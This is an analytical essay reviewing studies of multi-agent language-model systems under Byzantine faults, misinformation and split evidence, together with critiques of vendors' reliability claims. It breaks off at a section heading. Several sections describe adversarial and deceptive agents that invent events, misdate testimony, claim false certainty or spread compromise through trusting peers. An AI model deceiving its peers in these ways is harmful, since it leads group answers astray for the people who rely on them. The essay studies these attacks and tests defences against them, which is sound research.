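Fault-tolerance bounds assume that honest participants follow a fixed rule. In the Byzantine generals problem, a loyal general who hears "retreat" from a peer records one report of "retreat". The peer can't make that report count for more by repeating it or arguing well, and the general still passes on his own order unchanged. A language model doesn't separate recording a message from being influenced by it, so reading a peer's answer can change the model's own answer.

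The number of faulty participants must also stay below a known limit. Persuasion can raise that number during the discussion, and so can an attack that spreads from one agent to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious intent to peers that trust it, until the whole system is compromised.

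Even if agents don't communicate, a common cause can mislead more of them than the limit allows. The theorem doesn't require faults to be independent, but engineers usually assume independence when judging whether the limit is safe. Suppose that each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being misled. If the chances are independent, more than three agents, the limit for a group of ten, are misled only 1.3% of the time. If all ten use the same search result, they are misled together 10% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to share errors, even when their sources differ.

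In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues found that one attacker left 44.8% of the nine honest agents with the false answer. Counting the attacker, about five of the ten agents held it on average. Fault-tolerance bounds allow at most three faulty participants out of ten, or four if they all see the same messages. If misled agents count as faulty, the group exceeded both limits, even though it started well within them with only one attacker.

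This is only an illustration, because a persuaded agent is not fully Byzantine. It doesn't send conflicting messages to its peers or try to prevent agreement, and a good argument might still persuade it to change back. We could equally count it as an honest participant whose value has changed. The group would then have only one faulty member and the theorem would apply, but it would guarantee agreement on a list in which about half the answers are false. The theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer under either count.

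If f agents start out faulty and persuade a share c of the others, the number on the false side becomes

f + c(n − f)

In a group of ten with one attacker, the number of agents giving the false answer, including the attacker, stays within the limit of three only if the attacker persuades no more than 22% of the honest agents. In a group of a hundred, where the limit is 33, the attacker can persuade up to 32%. If the share persuaded stayed at 44.8%, about 45 of the hundred would hold the false answer. Adding honest agents therefore brings the group back within the limit only if it also reduces the share persuaded to less than about a third.

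### Groups that fail to agree

Language models may also fail to follow a rule for reaching agreement when nobody is trying to mislead them. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on a single number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

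Agreeing on a number is trivial for conventional programs when all participants are honest, because they can exchange their starting numbers and all choose the lowest. Yet groups of language-model agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without an adversary. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded 67.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

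Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The bound allows for up to three, but even one sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. The instructions told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, so this is weak evidence that adversaries can block a group more easily than they can steer it. The voting rule also made blocking easier. If four Byzantine agents refused to vote to stop, the group could stop only if all eight honest agents voted to.

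These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that some procedure will work but not that any group of participants will find it. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested this distinction directly in a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some Byzantine agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to stop the honest agents from agreeing. The prompt advised honest agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals but gave them no exact rule.

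With 15 honest agents, the bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones. When there were six, the honest agents never agreed in 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two or four, the success rate ranged from 0 to 80%, depending partly on how randomly the model chose its words. Each of these rates comes from only ten trials, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the honest agents clearly can fail to agree even with fewer Byzantine agents than the bound allows.

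Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of conventional code that removed the most extreme proposals before the honest agents saw them. In the same tests with two or four Byzantine agents, the success rate rose to 100% in five of the six settings and to 90% in the sixth.

### Why numbers are easier to filter than claims

The filter sorts the proposals and drops the f lowest and the f highest. Suppose seven honest agents propose the numbers from 18 to 24 and three liars propose 0, 49 and 50. Dropping three from each end leaves 20, 21, 22 and 23.

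A liar's number can survive this filter only if it lies within the range of the honest proposals, where it is harmless. If a liar's number survives, the filter has dropped three numbers at least as high. At most two of them came from the other liars, so at least one came from an honest agent. By the same reasoning, the filter has also dropped an honest number at least as low, so the surviving number lies between two honest proposals. The filter doesn't need to identify the liars or judge what they say.

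In the experiment, the filter worked with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their adversaries pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and that a cleverer adversary could stay within the honest range. The filter also helped when there were no adversaries. Setting it to expect six adversaries raised the success rate among 15 honest agents from 60% to 100%. Dropping six numbers from each end leaves each agent with at most three to choose from, and these will be nearly the same for everyone. Much of the success probably came from the code making most of the decision.

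Staying within the honest range is useful for clock readings, where the exact number matters little, but less useful for factual questions. If some honest agents remember a treaty as being from 1840 and others from 1848, a liar can propose 1844, which is within the range but still wrong. If only one agent knows the right year and that year is later than every other proposal, the filter will remove it.

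Most claims can't be put in order. For example, neither Amsterdam nor Orchies is an extreme value for a painter's birthplace. Discarding the smaller cluster of answers, as Wolf and colleagues did, keeps whichever answer is most common. Doing better requires judging what the answers say, and a persuasive falsehood can also mislead a language model that does the judging.

### Letting each agent score its peers

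*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter to text by ranking answers by score instead of ordering numbers by size. Each agent answers the question, then rates its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. It discards up to f neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer after reading the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

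Discarding messages could cut parts of a network off from each other, so Lee and colleagues require the network to be well connected. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with f + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This ensures that even after every agent has ignored f neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. They also assume that no reliable agent has more than f Byzantine neighbours.

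A fully connected group of seven meets the connection requirement for f = 3. The smaller of any two non-overlapping subgroups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside its subgroup. The classical bound would require ten agents. Lee and colleagues need only seven because they prove something weaker than agreement. They show that every message an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gave to a reliable agent's answer. The agent assigns the scores itself, so a convincing false answer can satisfy this condition.

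Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, four of them strong and honest. In most tests, the other three were two weaker honest agents and one adversary. The researchers count the weaker agents as Byzantine too because they are often wrong. They compared their method with an earlier one, CP-WBFT, in which each agent reports its confidence and the group favours confident answers. The adversaries always claimed complete confidence. The table shows how accurate the strong agents were before and after discussion in fully connected groups.

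| Questions and strong model | Agents report their own confidence | Agents score their peers |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Everyday reasoning, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Trusting self-reported confidence clearly worked very badly, but CP-WBFT is easy to beat because an adversary can control it just by claiming to be certain. The adversaries were also fairly unconvincing, since they repeated prepared answers from a weak model and did not respond to objections. Mathematical answers are easier to check than remembered facts.

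In the last row, the group had four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. All four honest agents were right on every problem before the discussion, so an immediate vote would have been right every time, by at least four to three. After six rounds of filtered discussion, the majority was right on 93.3% of problems. With seven agents, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for the vote. Filtering is a good way to limit the damage from discussion, but in this test the group would have done better to vote without discussing.

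Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well agents judge answers. An agent that is overconfident in a wrong answer may give its correct neighbours low scores, discard them, and stay wrong.

### Sealing the votes before discussion

A defender of the classical approach can reply that the bounds still hold if the agents vote before they talk. As in independent voting, no agent would see the others' answers before giving its own, and a conventional program would record and count the votes, so a persuasive message couldn't change them. The agents could still discuss the question afterwards, perhaps to write an explanation, as long as the discussion didn't change the count.

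This reply is sound. In many systems, a single program calls all the models and can count their answers. If developers trust that program, they don't need a Byzantine agreement procedure. They would need one if the agents ran on different organizations' computers and there was no trusted party to count the votes. In that case, conventional code should exchange the sealed votes, because language models prompted to reach agreement may not follow the procedure.

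Sealing the votes fixes the list of answers, and the honest agents will all agree on the tally, but the majority can still be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, honest agents are independently right 80% of the time, and attackers always vote for the false answer. In a group of ten with one attacker, the majority is right 91.4% of the time. With three attackers, which is still within the bound, it is right only 57.7% of the time, and the group ties another 27.5% of the time.

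Sealing votes also doesn't help if most of the agents read the same false page before voting, or if they all learned the same mistake in training. It prevents agents from reading each other's reasons and correcting their own mistakes before they vote. And an agent that needs information from a peer's document can't cast a useful vote until the peer shares it.

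## Tasks where each agent holds different evidence

Voting works when agents can answer a question alone. But suppose one agent has read a contract, another the invoices and a third the emails, and the answer depends on all three. No agent can cast an informed vote, and more votes don't help, so the agents have to tell each other what they know.

### A question that every agent gets wrong alone

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in human groups in 1985, using a task known as a hidden profile. All members receive shared information that favours a wrong option. Each member also holds some private information, and the group can identify the right option only by pooling it.

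Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a version for language models. Five agents form a hiring panel and have to choose the candidate with more positive findings, all of which count equally. In the hardest version, the evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | Findings for the stronger candidate | Findings for the weaker candidate |
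|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 1 | 3 |
| One agent's private notes | 2 | 1 |
| Everything one agent can see | 3 | 4 |
| All five agents' evidence together | 11 | 8 |

Agents that count correctly all pick the weaker candidate, so their vote is unanimous and wrong. Discussion can fix this, depending on what the agents share. If each agent shares one finding for the stronger candidate, every agent sees that candidate ahead 7 to 4, but if each shares a finding that supports its current answer, every agent sees the weaker candidate ahead 8 to 3.

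People often fail hidden-profile tasks because they discuss what everyone already knows and look for support for their initial preference. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in studies of human groups, how much private information members share predicts the quality of the group's decision better than how much they talk.

### What a conversation can add

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when a conversation can add information. Let Y be the right answer, S everything that all the agents can read, X₁ to Xₙ their private evidence, and H the transcript of their conversation. Then

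I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ | S)

Each side measures how much a reader who already knows S would learn about the answer, from the transcript on the left and from the private evidence on the right. The agents write their messages using only the shared text, their private evidence and some randomness, so the transcript can't reveal more than the private evidence does. If the private evidence adds nothing to S, the right side is zero and no conversation can add information about the answer. As with Tran and Kiela's inequality, real agents may still gain from talking because they are not ideal readers. Outside feedback, such as the executor's error messages in the programming team, can also add information.

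If the right side is above zero, conversation can help, but the agents still have to share their evidence, understand it and combine it correctly. Some tasks require all of the evidence. Suppose that three agents each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1 chosen by a fair coin toss, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows all three bits can work out the answer, but one that knows only one or two can do no better than guess, because the missing bits are equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1.

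### Finding an object that has moved

Yan and colleagues tested whether one deceptive agent can stop a group from combining its evidence. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves three to five times and five agents each see only part of what happens. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Mason sees Hannah's move but not Lucas's, so he can truthfully report that he last saw the turnip in the bottle. Lucas knows he returned it to the pantry, but not whether somebody moved it later.

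In every story, two agents saw the final move. One of them, the key agent, was honest in one condition and deceptive in the other. The other four agents always had enough evidence between them to work out the final location, but none of them did alone. All five agents ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. They answered privately before communicating, again after reading one another's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. They could answer "unknown".

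The deceptive agent always argued for the object's second-to-last location, the decoy. In a third of the stories, it invented another move that returned the object there. In another third, it claimed that an old sighting was more recent than the final move, and in the rest, it presented another agent's old report as the latest. The table shows the final answers of the other four agents, and a majority means at least three of them.

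| Result after discussion | Key agent honest | Key agent deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the decoy | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Being good at combining honest evidence did not protect a model from deception. Grok-4.5 had the highest success rate when every agent was honest and the lowest when the key agent lied.

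About 85% of the final gap in majorities for the truth, between groups where everyone was honest and groups where the key agent lied, was already there once the agents had read the testimony and before discussion began. When everyone was honest, discussion raised the share of groups with a majority for the truth by 10.8 points. When the key agent lied, discussion mainly turned uncertainty into error, raising the share with a majority for the decoy by 15.8 points.

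In these conversations, the other witness to the final move still reported it honestly. The three remaining agents mentioned each witness's testimony about equally often, but they endorsed the false testimony in up to 70.7% of their statements and the true testimony in only about a quarter.

The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how badly the agents reasoned. They knew that at most one participant might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues had designed the false testimony to leave exactly two consistent accounts. The object was at its true location if the key agent was unreliable, or at the decoy if the other witness was. So "unknown" was a reasonable answer for an agent that hadn't seen the final move. The clearer failure is that 43.3% of groups settled on the decoy.

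Yan and colleagues tested whether the deceptive agent had to keep arguing by removing the key agent after its testimony, using only GPT-5.5. When the key agent left without giving evidence, the other four reached a majority for the truth in 93 of 120 stories (77.5%). When it left after giving false testimony, the rate was 46.7 percentage points lower, similar to the result when the deceptive agent stayed. In the last round, 72% of the honest agents that still cited the false testimony endorsed its conclusion.

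The group therefore did much better when the key agent gave no testimony than when it gave false testimony. Wolf and colleagues found much the same in their reading test. This suggests that an agent that sincerely reports a false document could do similar damage without persisting, provided its report is as detailed and consistent as those in this test.

### Honest agents that don't pool their evidence

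Groups can also fail at these tasks when no agent lies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice among four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right candidate. The table shows the results on 200 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
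| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of five with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Voting did worse with more samples because most of them favoured the decoy. Debate beat voting, but it did no better than guessing or the placebo with messages from other questions, so its advantage over voting is not evidence that the agents pooled what they knew.

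The placebo's accuracy probably moved towards 25% because the same four candidate names appeared in every question, so irrelevant messages could scatter the answers among them. In a further analysis, 78.7% of first-round answers named the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named it, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time after reading their real messages, but 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. Real messages mostly repeated the decoy, and the agents mentioned all of their private criteria on only 6% of questions.

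This result came from a small model on an artificial task, and the groups of newer models in the moving-object stories pooled honest evidence far better. Yan and colleagues also made every agent submit its observations before the discussion, so the agents did not have to identify their evidence as important before sharing it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much this requirement helped.

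Mansuri and colleagues examined whether agents keep quiet when they disagree. Suppose that nearly all agents hold the wrong answer and a few hold the right one. An agent with the right answer sides publicly with the majority with probability c, and if it does, it also gives up its private answer with probability a. If it speaks up instead, its dissent makes agents reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which this moves them to the right answer. The correct minority grows if

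(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently, c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold their dissent less than 54.5% of the time. If a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models by comparing public answers with separate private ones. On their own hidden-profile task and on two of three other tests, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above this limit. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly even if they disagreed with everyone, and more when told to value agreement.

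Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but when they sided with the majority in public, they were more likely to adopt its answer in private too. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and hold back evidence for the right one. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, used shared evidence less effectively but revealed the decisive facts more often, and gained more overall.

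The formula tracks only whether answers are right, not the evidence behind them. Groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than it predicts, and they did so when hidden clues reached the shared record. In another test, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld dissent. Making agents always withhold it nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, but making them never withhold it increased the gain for only one of four models. Encouraging agents to disagree may therefore do little unless they also share the facts behind their disagreement.

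### Facts that disappear during discussion

Even after an agent discloses a fact, the group may drop it before the final answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could affect the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a position to argue for, wrote a post that mentioned all its facts, and then revised it over three rounds after reading the other agents' posts. A fact counted as surviving if any agent still mentioned it.

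By the end, groups had lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose posts. When all the agents read each other's posts about the news, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the facts. It lost 19.2% over three rounds without interaction, so reading the other posts caused much of the loss.

The design made it easy for agents to lose facts. After the first post, the prompt contained the agents' previous posts but not the original facts, and agents had to write a single paragraph. Once a fact was missing from every post, no agent could look it up. A system that kept the original documents available might lose much less information.

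Wan and colleagues also tested groups on moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. But choosing only these cases set the single model's error rate at zero, so the groups could not do better. The single model might have missed some of them on a second attempt, and its error rate on that attempt would be the fairer baseline.

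In another test, one agent received false information about a news story, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their conclusions. GPT-4.1 had recognized all of these falsehoods when it could read the full story. Checking a claim against an article is easier than noticing a false claim in a discussion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group. It does show that the full story contained enough evidence to reject the falsehoods, although no honest agent had all of that evidence.

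### Testimony that nobody can check

An agent can't check what a peer saw or read unless it has access to the same source. The exclusive-or example is an extreme case. If one agent misreports its bit, the others will calculate the wrong answer every time, and they can't detect the mistake from their own bits.

Suppose each agent has an independent 5% chance of misreporting its bit. The answer is wrong whenever an odd number of reports are false, which happens 13.6% of the time with three agents and 32.6% of the time with ten. If each of three agents could answer the whole question alone with the same independent 5% chance of error, their majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Extra agents therefore add ways to fail when the answer needs every agent's evidence, even though they make a vote more reliable when each agent can answer alone.

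As an answer depends more on facts that other agents hold, a group can add more, but each agent can verify less of what it hears. This leaves the group more exposed to false claims.

Overlapping evidence reduces the danger. If three agents independently observed each bit and the group took the majority report for each, the answer would be wrong only 2.1% of the time, but this would take nine agents instead of three. In the moving-object stories, two agents saw the final move, which was enough to reveal a conflict but not to resolve it. Overlap helps only if the agents have separate sources.

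### Giving one model all the evidence

Comparing a group with a single model that has all the evidence would show whether dividing the evidence causes the group's errors. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the same model answered most questions correctly when it had all the evidence, so dividing it did cause the errors.

Yan and colleagues did not compare their groups with a single model. That comparison would need two versions. In the first, the model would read all the true observations, including the key agent's. There would be no deception, so its accuracy would show how much honest groups lose by splitting the evidence. In the second, the model would read all the testimony, including the false account, which would show whether discussion adds to the harm. If this model also chose the decoy in about 43% of stories, the false testimony would be enough to explain the error. If it mostly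 answered "unknown", the exchange between agents would be a likely cause.

A related test tentatively supports the second result. Yan and colleagues had three observers read the full public record of conversations with a deceptive agent, without taking part. The observers were misled less often than the participants, with a majority choosing the decoy in 18 runs, compared with 51. They were no better at finding the truth, which a majority chose in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. However, the participants also had private observations, some of which supported the decoy.

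Sometimes no single model can have all the evidence, for example because two companies will not share their files. The realistic alternative to a group is then a model with only part of the evidence. In the moving-object stories, before the agents communicated, about 7% of their answers were right, about 7% named the decoy, and more than three quarters were "unknown". After a discussion with a deceptive agent, 24.4% of the honest agents' answers were right, but far more named the decoy than before. Whether that group is better than a lone agent depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

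## What follows for systems sold as more reliable

Companies that offer multi-agent systems mostly advertise accuracy, sometimes along with reliability or safety. But accuracy on questions with sound sources doesn't show how a system handles a false source. A system may also beat a single model only because it uses more computation. The results that Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 and 2026 leave both problems largely unresolved.

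### What the developers measured

In Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent plans the work, creates subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The post gives no scores, so this could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

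Extra computation probably explains much of that lead. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its main comparison therefore supports the product as a way to do more research, but doesn't show that agents catch each other's errors.

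Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a research demonstration not approved for clinical use, simulates a panel of doctors. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) argue that coordinating several models can improve safety and resilience. They report that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for experienced physicians.

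The technical paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), includes a more useful baseline. It turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a physician or model started with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. The table shows the results for physicians and for OpenAI's o3 model.

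| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing a panel of five doctors | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels, with another panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 already had most of the lead over physicians. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians were 21 generalists working without their usual textbooks and colleagues. Nori and colleagues had barred online searches because the original cases are on the internet.

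The single panel's 3.3-point gain over o3 was not statistically significant, though its cost savings were. The panel did significantly improve accuracy with most other models. But its instructions also told the model to track competing diagnoses, look for evidence against the leading one, and avoid wasteful tests, while the short prompt only explained how to ask questions and order tests. A fairer baseline would give the same advice to a model playing a single doctor. The combined panels did significantly beat o3, but they should be compared with several independent runs of o3, using the same method to choose among them.

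The exercises could not test resistance to false information. A model with access to the whole case answered every question, and if the published case lacked a result, it generated one consistent with the rest. The panel therefore never had to deal with a mislabelled blood sample or a misread scan, except by accident.

xAI makes the most direct claim about reliability. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announces that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel, "sets a new standard for performance and reliability". The evidence consists of accuracy scores, including 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. xAI reports no separate measure of reliability and no vote among independent Grok 4 answers with the same computation.

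Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* reports Musk saying that the agents work independently and then compare their results, and that often only one has found the solution. In those cases, discussion could do better than a vote, which would discard the one right answer, but only if the other agents recognize that it is right. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents that were right but had no support nearly always abandoned their answers after reading their peers' reasons. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, and a correct mathematical solution may be easier to recognize.

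In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, its tool for writing research reports. One model drafts the report and a second model reviews it. The launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*, the lead in factual accuracy was 2.58 points.

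The baseline was a rival product's published score. Two products can differ in their search tools, prompts and models, so the lead doesn't show what Critique contributed. To find out, Microsoft would have to compare Researcher with and without it. Judging by the developers' descriptions, none of the tests behind these claims included a planted falsehood.

### Choosing a design

Before agents discuss a question, the developer should record each agent's answer. This takes almost no extra work, because agents in a debate write a first answer anyway. The developer can then use the answer reached by discussion only for the kinds of question on which discussion has proved more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Agents given different documents may be unable to answer that early, but they can record what their documents contain before they learn which answer the others favour.

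The next choice is whether agents share sources, which determines how many of them a false page can reach. Suppose 5% of pages are false. If three agents read the same page, all three are exposed 5% of the time. If they read separate pages with independent errors, at least one agent is exposed 14.3% of the time, but a majority is exposed only 0.7% of the time. Separate pages protect the majority in this way only if they have different origins, since two news sites that copy one press release can repeat the same error.

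The best way to combine answers depends on whether the agents share a source. Becker and colleagues compared debate with a vote among agents that had the same exposure to a false passage. Debate was no better when one of three agents had read the passage, and it helped mainly when two or three had. Developers whose agents use separate sources can therefore usually have them vote without discussion. If the agents share a source, voting offers little protection, and discussion may recover some of the lost accuracy.

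For systems that do use discussion, voting beat consensus by up to 13 points when one of three agents was exposed. When all three were exposed, consensus matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points. This pattern didn't hold in groups of five, where consensus was at least as accurate as voting at almost every exposure level, partly because one model's final answers were sometimes unreadable and counted as lost votes.

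Consensus also makes the speaking order important, because the last speaker decides the answer. In these debates, the misinformed agent's answer prevailed in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Shuffling the order would stop the same agent from always speaking last, but one agent would still decide the answer to each question. A vote avoids this problem. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent always writes the final answer, so its ability to spot a doubtful report matters more than any one subagent's.

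Mixing models can protect a group from a weakness that copies of one model would share. On questions of moral judgment, false passages written by GLM-4.7 lowered its own accuracy by 54.1 points and Llama 3.3's by 35.5. However, adding a weaker model for variety may lower the accuracy of the group's vote. A mixture can also help when the models don't talk to each other. For example, the Model Council feature in Microsoft's Researcher compares several models' responses to the same question, so the user can see where they disagree.

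Where an external check is available, it should take priority over another agent's opinion. For code, that check can be running the program, because an agent's argument can't change whether it crashes. In research, the nearest equivalent is checking whether a cited page supports the claim. Anthropic uses a model to grade research reports, and the model tests factual accuracy this way. The test catches invented claims but misses false ones copied accurately from a bad page, so the grader also has to judge the quality of the sources.

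Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents consistently chose content farms, sites designed to rank highly in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped. More agents with the same tendency would not have solved the problem, because they would have chosen the same kind of page.

### A warning and a verifier

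Becker and colleagues tested a defence that adds one sentence to the prompt, warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in the cases where the other two had not already secured the right answer.

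A warning would do little good if it also made agents ignore true documents. Under voting, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points when the passage was true or absent, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But with only about 100 to 150 questions per task, the tests could have missed a loss of a few points. The warning is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add, but a developer should check it on true documents too.

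The subject of the warning also matters. This one cast doubt on a document. Amayuelas and colleagues found that warning agents about a possible adversary among their peers helped only some models. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, mentioning malicious agents made honest ones less likely to agree.

The second defence was a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. Becker and colleagues tested it with one misinformed agent in the group. The verifier changed between 2 and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two models on moral questions. Because its list came after the agents had stated their solutions, they conclude that a defence has to act during the discussion. That is plausible, but they did not test an earlier verifier.

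Another possible reason is that the verifier could only comment. In McAllister and colleagues' programming chain, the repair step worked because the last agent could rewrite the program. A verifier of factual claims also needs something to check them against, and the presence or absence of a supporting passage does not settle whether a claim is true.

These debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the exposure-matched vote of three. A developer could use the tokens from one debate to run a vote of roughly 30 samples. But if the main concern is a false page, the developer should probably use the tokens to find and read a second source, since all 30 samples could make the same mistake after reading the same page.

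### What a robustness claim should report

A buyer needs six kinds of information to judge whether a group resists misinformation better than a single model:

- The exposure level, with results for every level from no agents to all of them.
- The accuracy of an exposure-matched vote at each of these levels.
- The token budget of each system, with a vote large enough to use as many tokens as the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends declaring which resources a comparison will match before looking at the results.
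- The rates of harmful and corrective flips, for agents that read their peers and for agents that reconsider alone.
- The answers agents give in private after the discussion. As Huang and colleagues found in *Believed but Not Said*, a transcript can hide much of the damage.
- The results with no falsehood, which show whether the group resists false information better or is simply more accurate on everything.

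Suppose a company sells a system in which three copies of a model debate, and advertises it as "20 points more accurate than a single model when a source is false". In the company's test, the debate was right 80% of the time when one of the three agents had read a false passage, while a single model that had read the passage was right 60% of the time. The table adds the missing baselines. Its figures are invented, but they take into account that copies of a model share many errors.

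| Baseline | Accuracy with no false passage | Accuracy with the false passage | Debate's lead with the false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that always reads the passage | 72% | 60% | 20 points |
| One model with a one-in-three chance of reading it | 72% | 68% | 12 points |
| Vote of three samples, one exposed | 78% | 75% | 5 points |
| Vote of 15 samples, five exposed | 82% | 78% | 2 points |

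The first 8 points disappear once the single model is as likely as each debater to read the passage. Voting accounts for another 7, and 3 more disappear when the single model uses as many tokens as the debate, which here is equivalent to 15 samples. The remaining 2 points might come from the discussion.

With no false passage, the debate is right 84% of the time and the large vote 82%. Adding the passage lowers both by 4 points, so the debate keeps its 2-point lead. This remaining advantage is in general accuracy, and the debate is no more resistant to misinformation than the vote.

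Even those 2 points could be due to chance. If the company tested both systems on 200 questions, and on 10% of them only one system was right, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 1,000 questions.

The discussion's share of the gain may be smaller still, because agents might change some of their answers without reading their peers. Over 100 questions, the three debaters give 300 first answers, of which 204 are right. If the debate corrects 42 wrong answers and spoils 12 right ones, the net gain is 30. If agents that reconsider alone correct 30 and spoil 9, a net gain of 21, then only 9 of the debate's 30 extra right answers come from reading peers. The vote of 15 doesn't measure the effect of reconsidering, because it uses only first answers.

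Private answers could also show that agents are misled more often than their messages suggest. Suppose that unexposed agents endorse the false claim in 5% of their final messages but give it as their private answer 15% of the time. A customer who checks only the transcripts would miss at least two thirds of the misled private answers. This could cause trouble if the same agents start another task with the conversation still in their prompts.

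The company also has to report how often the debate is right when all three agents read the false passage. If it is right 64% of the time, its lead over the exposed single model is 4 points. For a product whose agents all use the same search results, the 4-point lead is the relevant one, because customers would seldom encounter the conditions that produce the advertised 20-point lead.

### Products that divide the work

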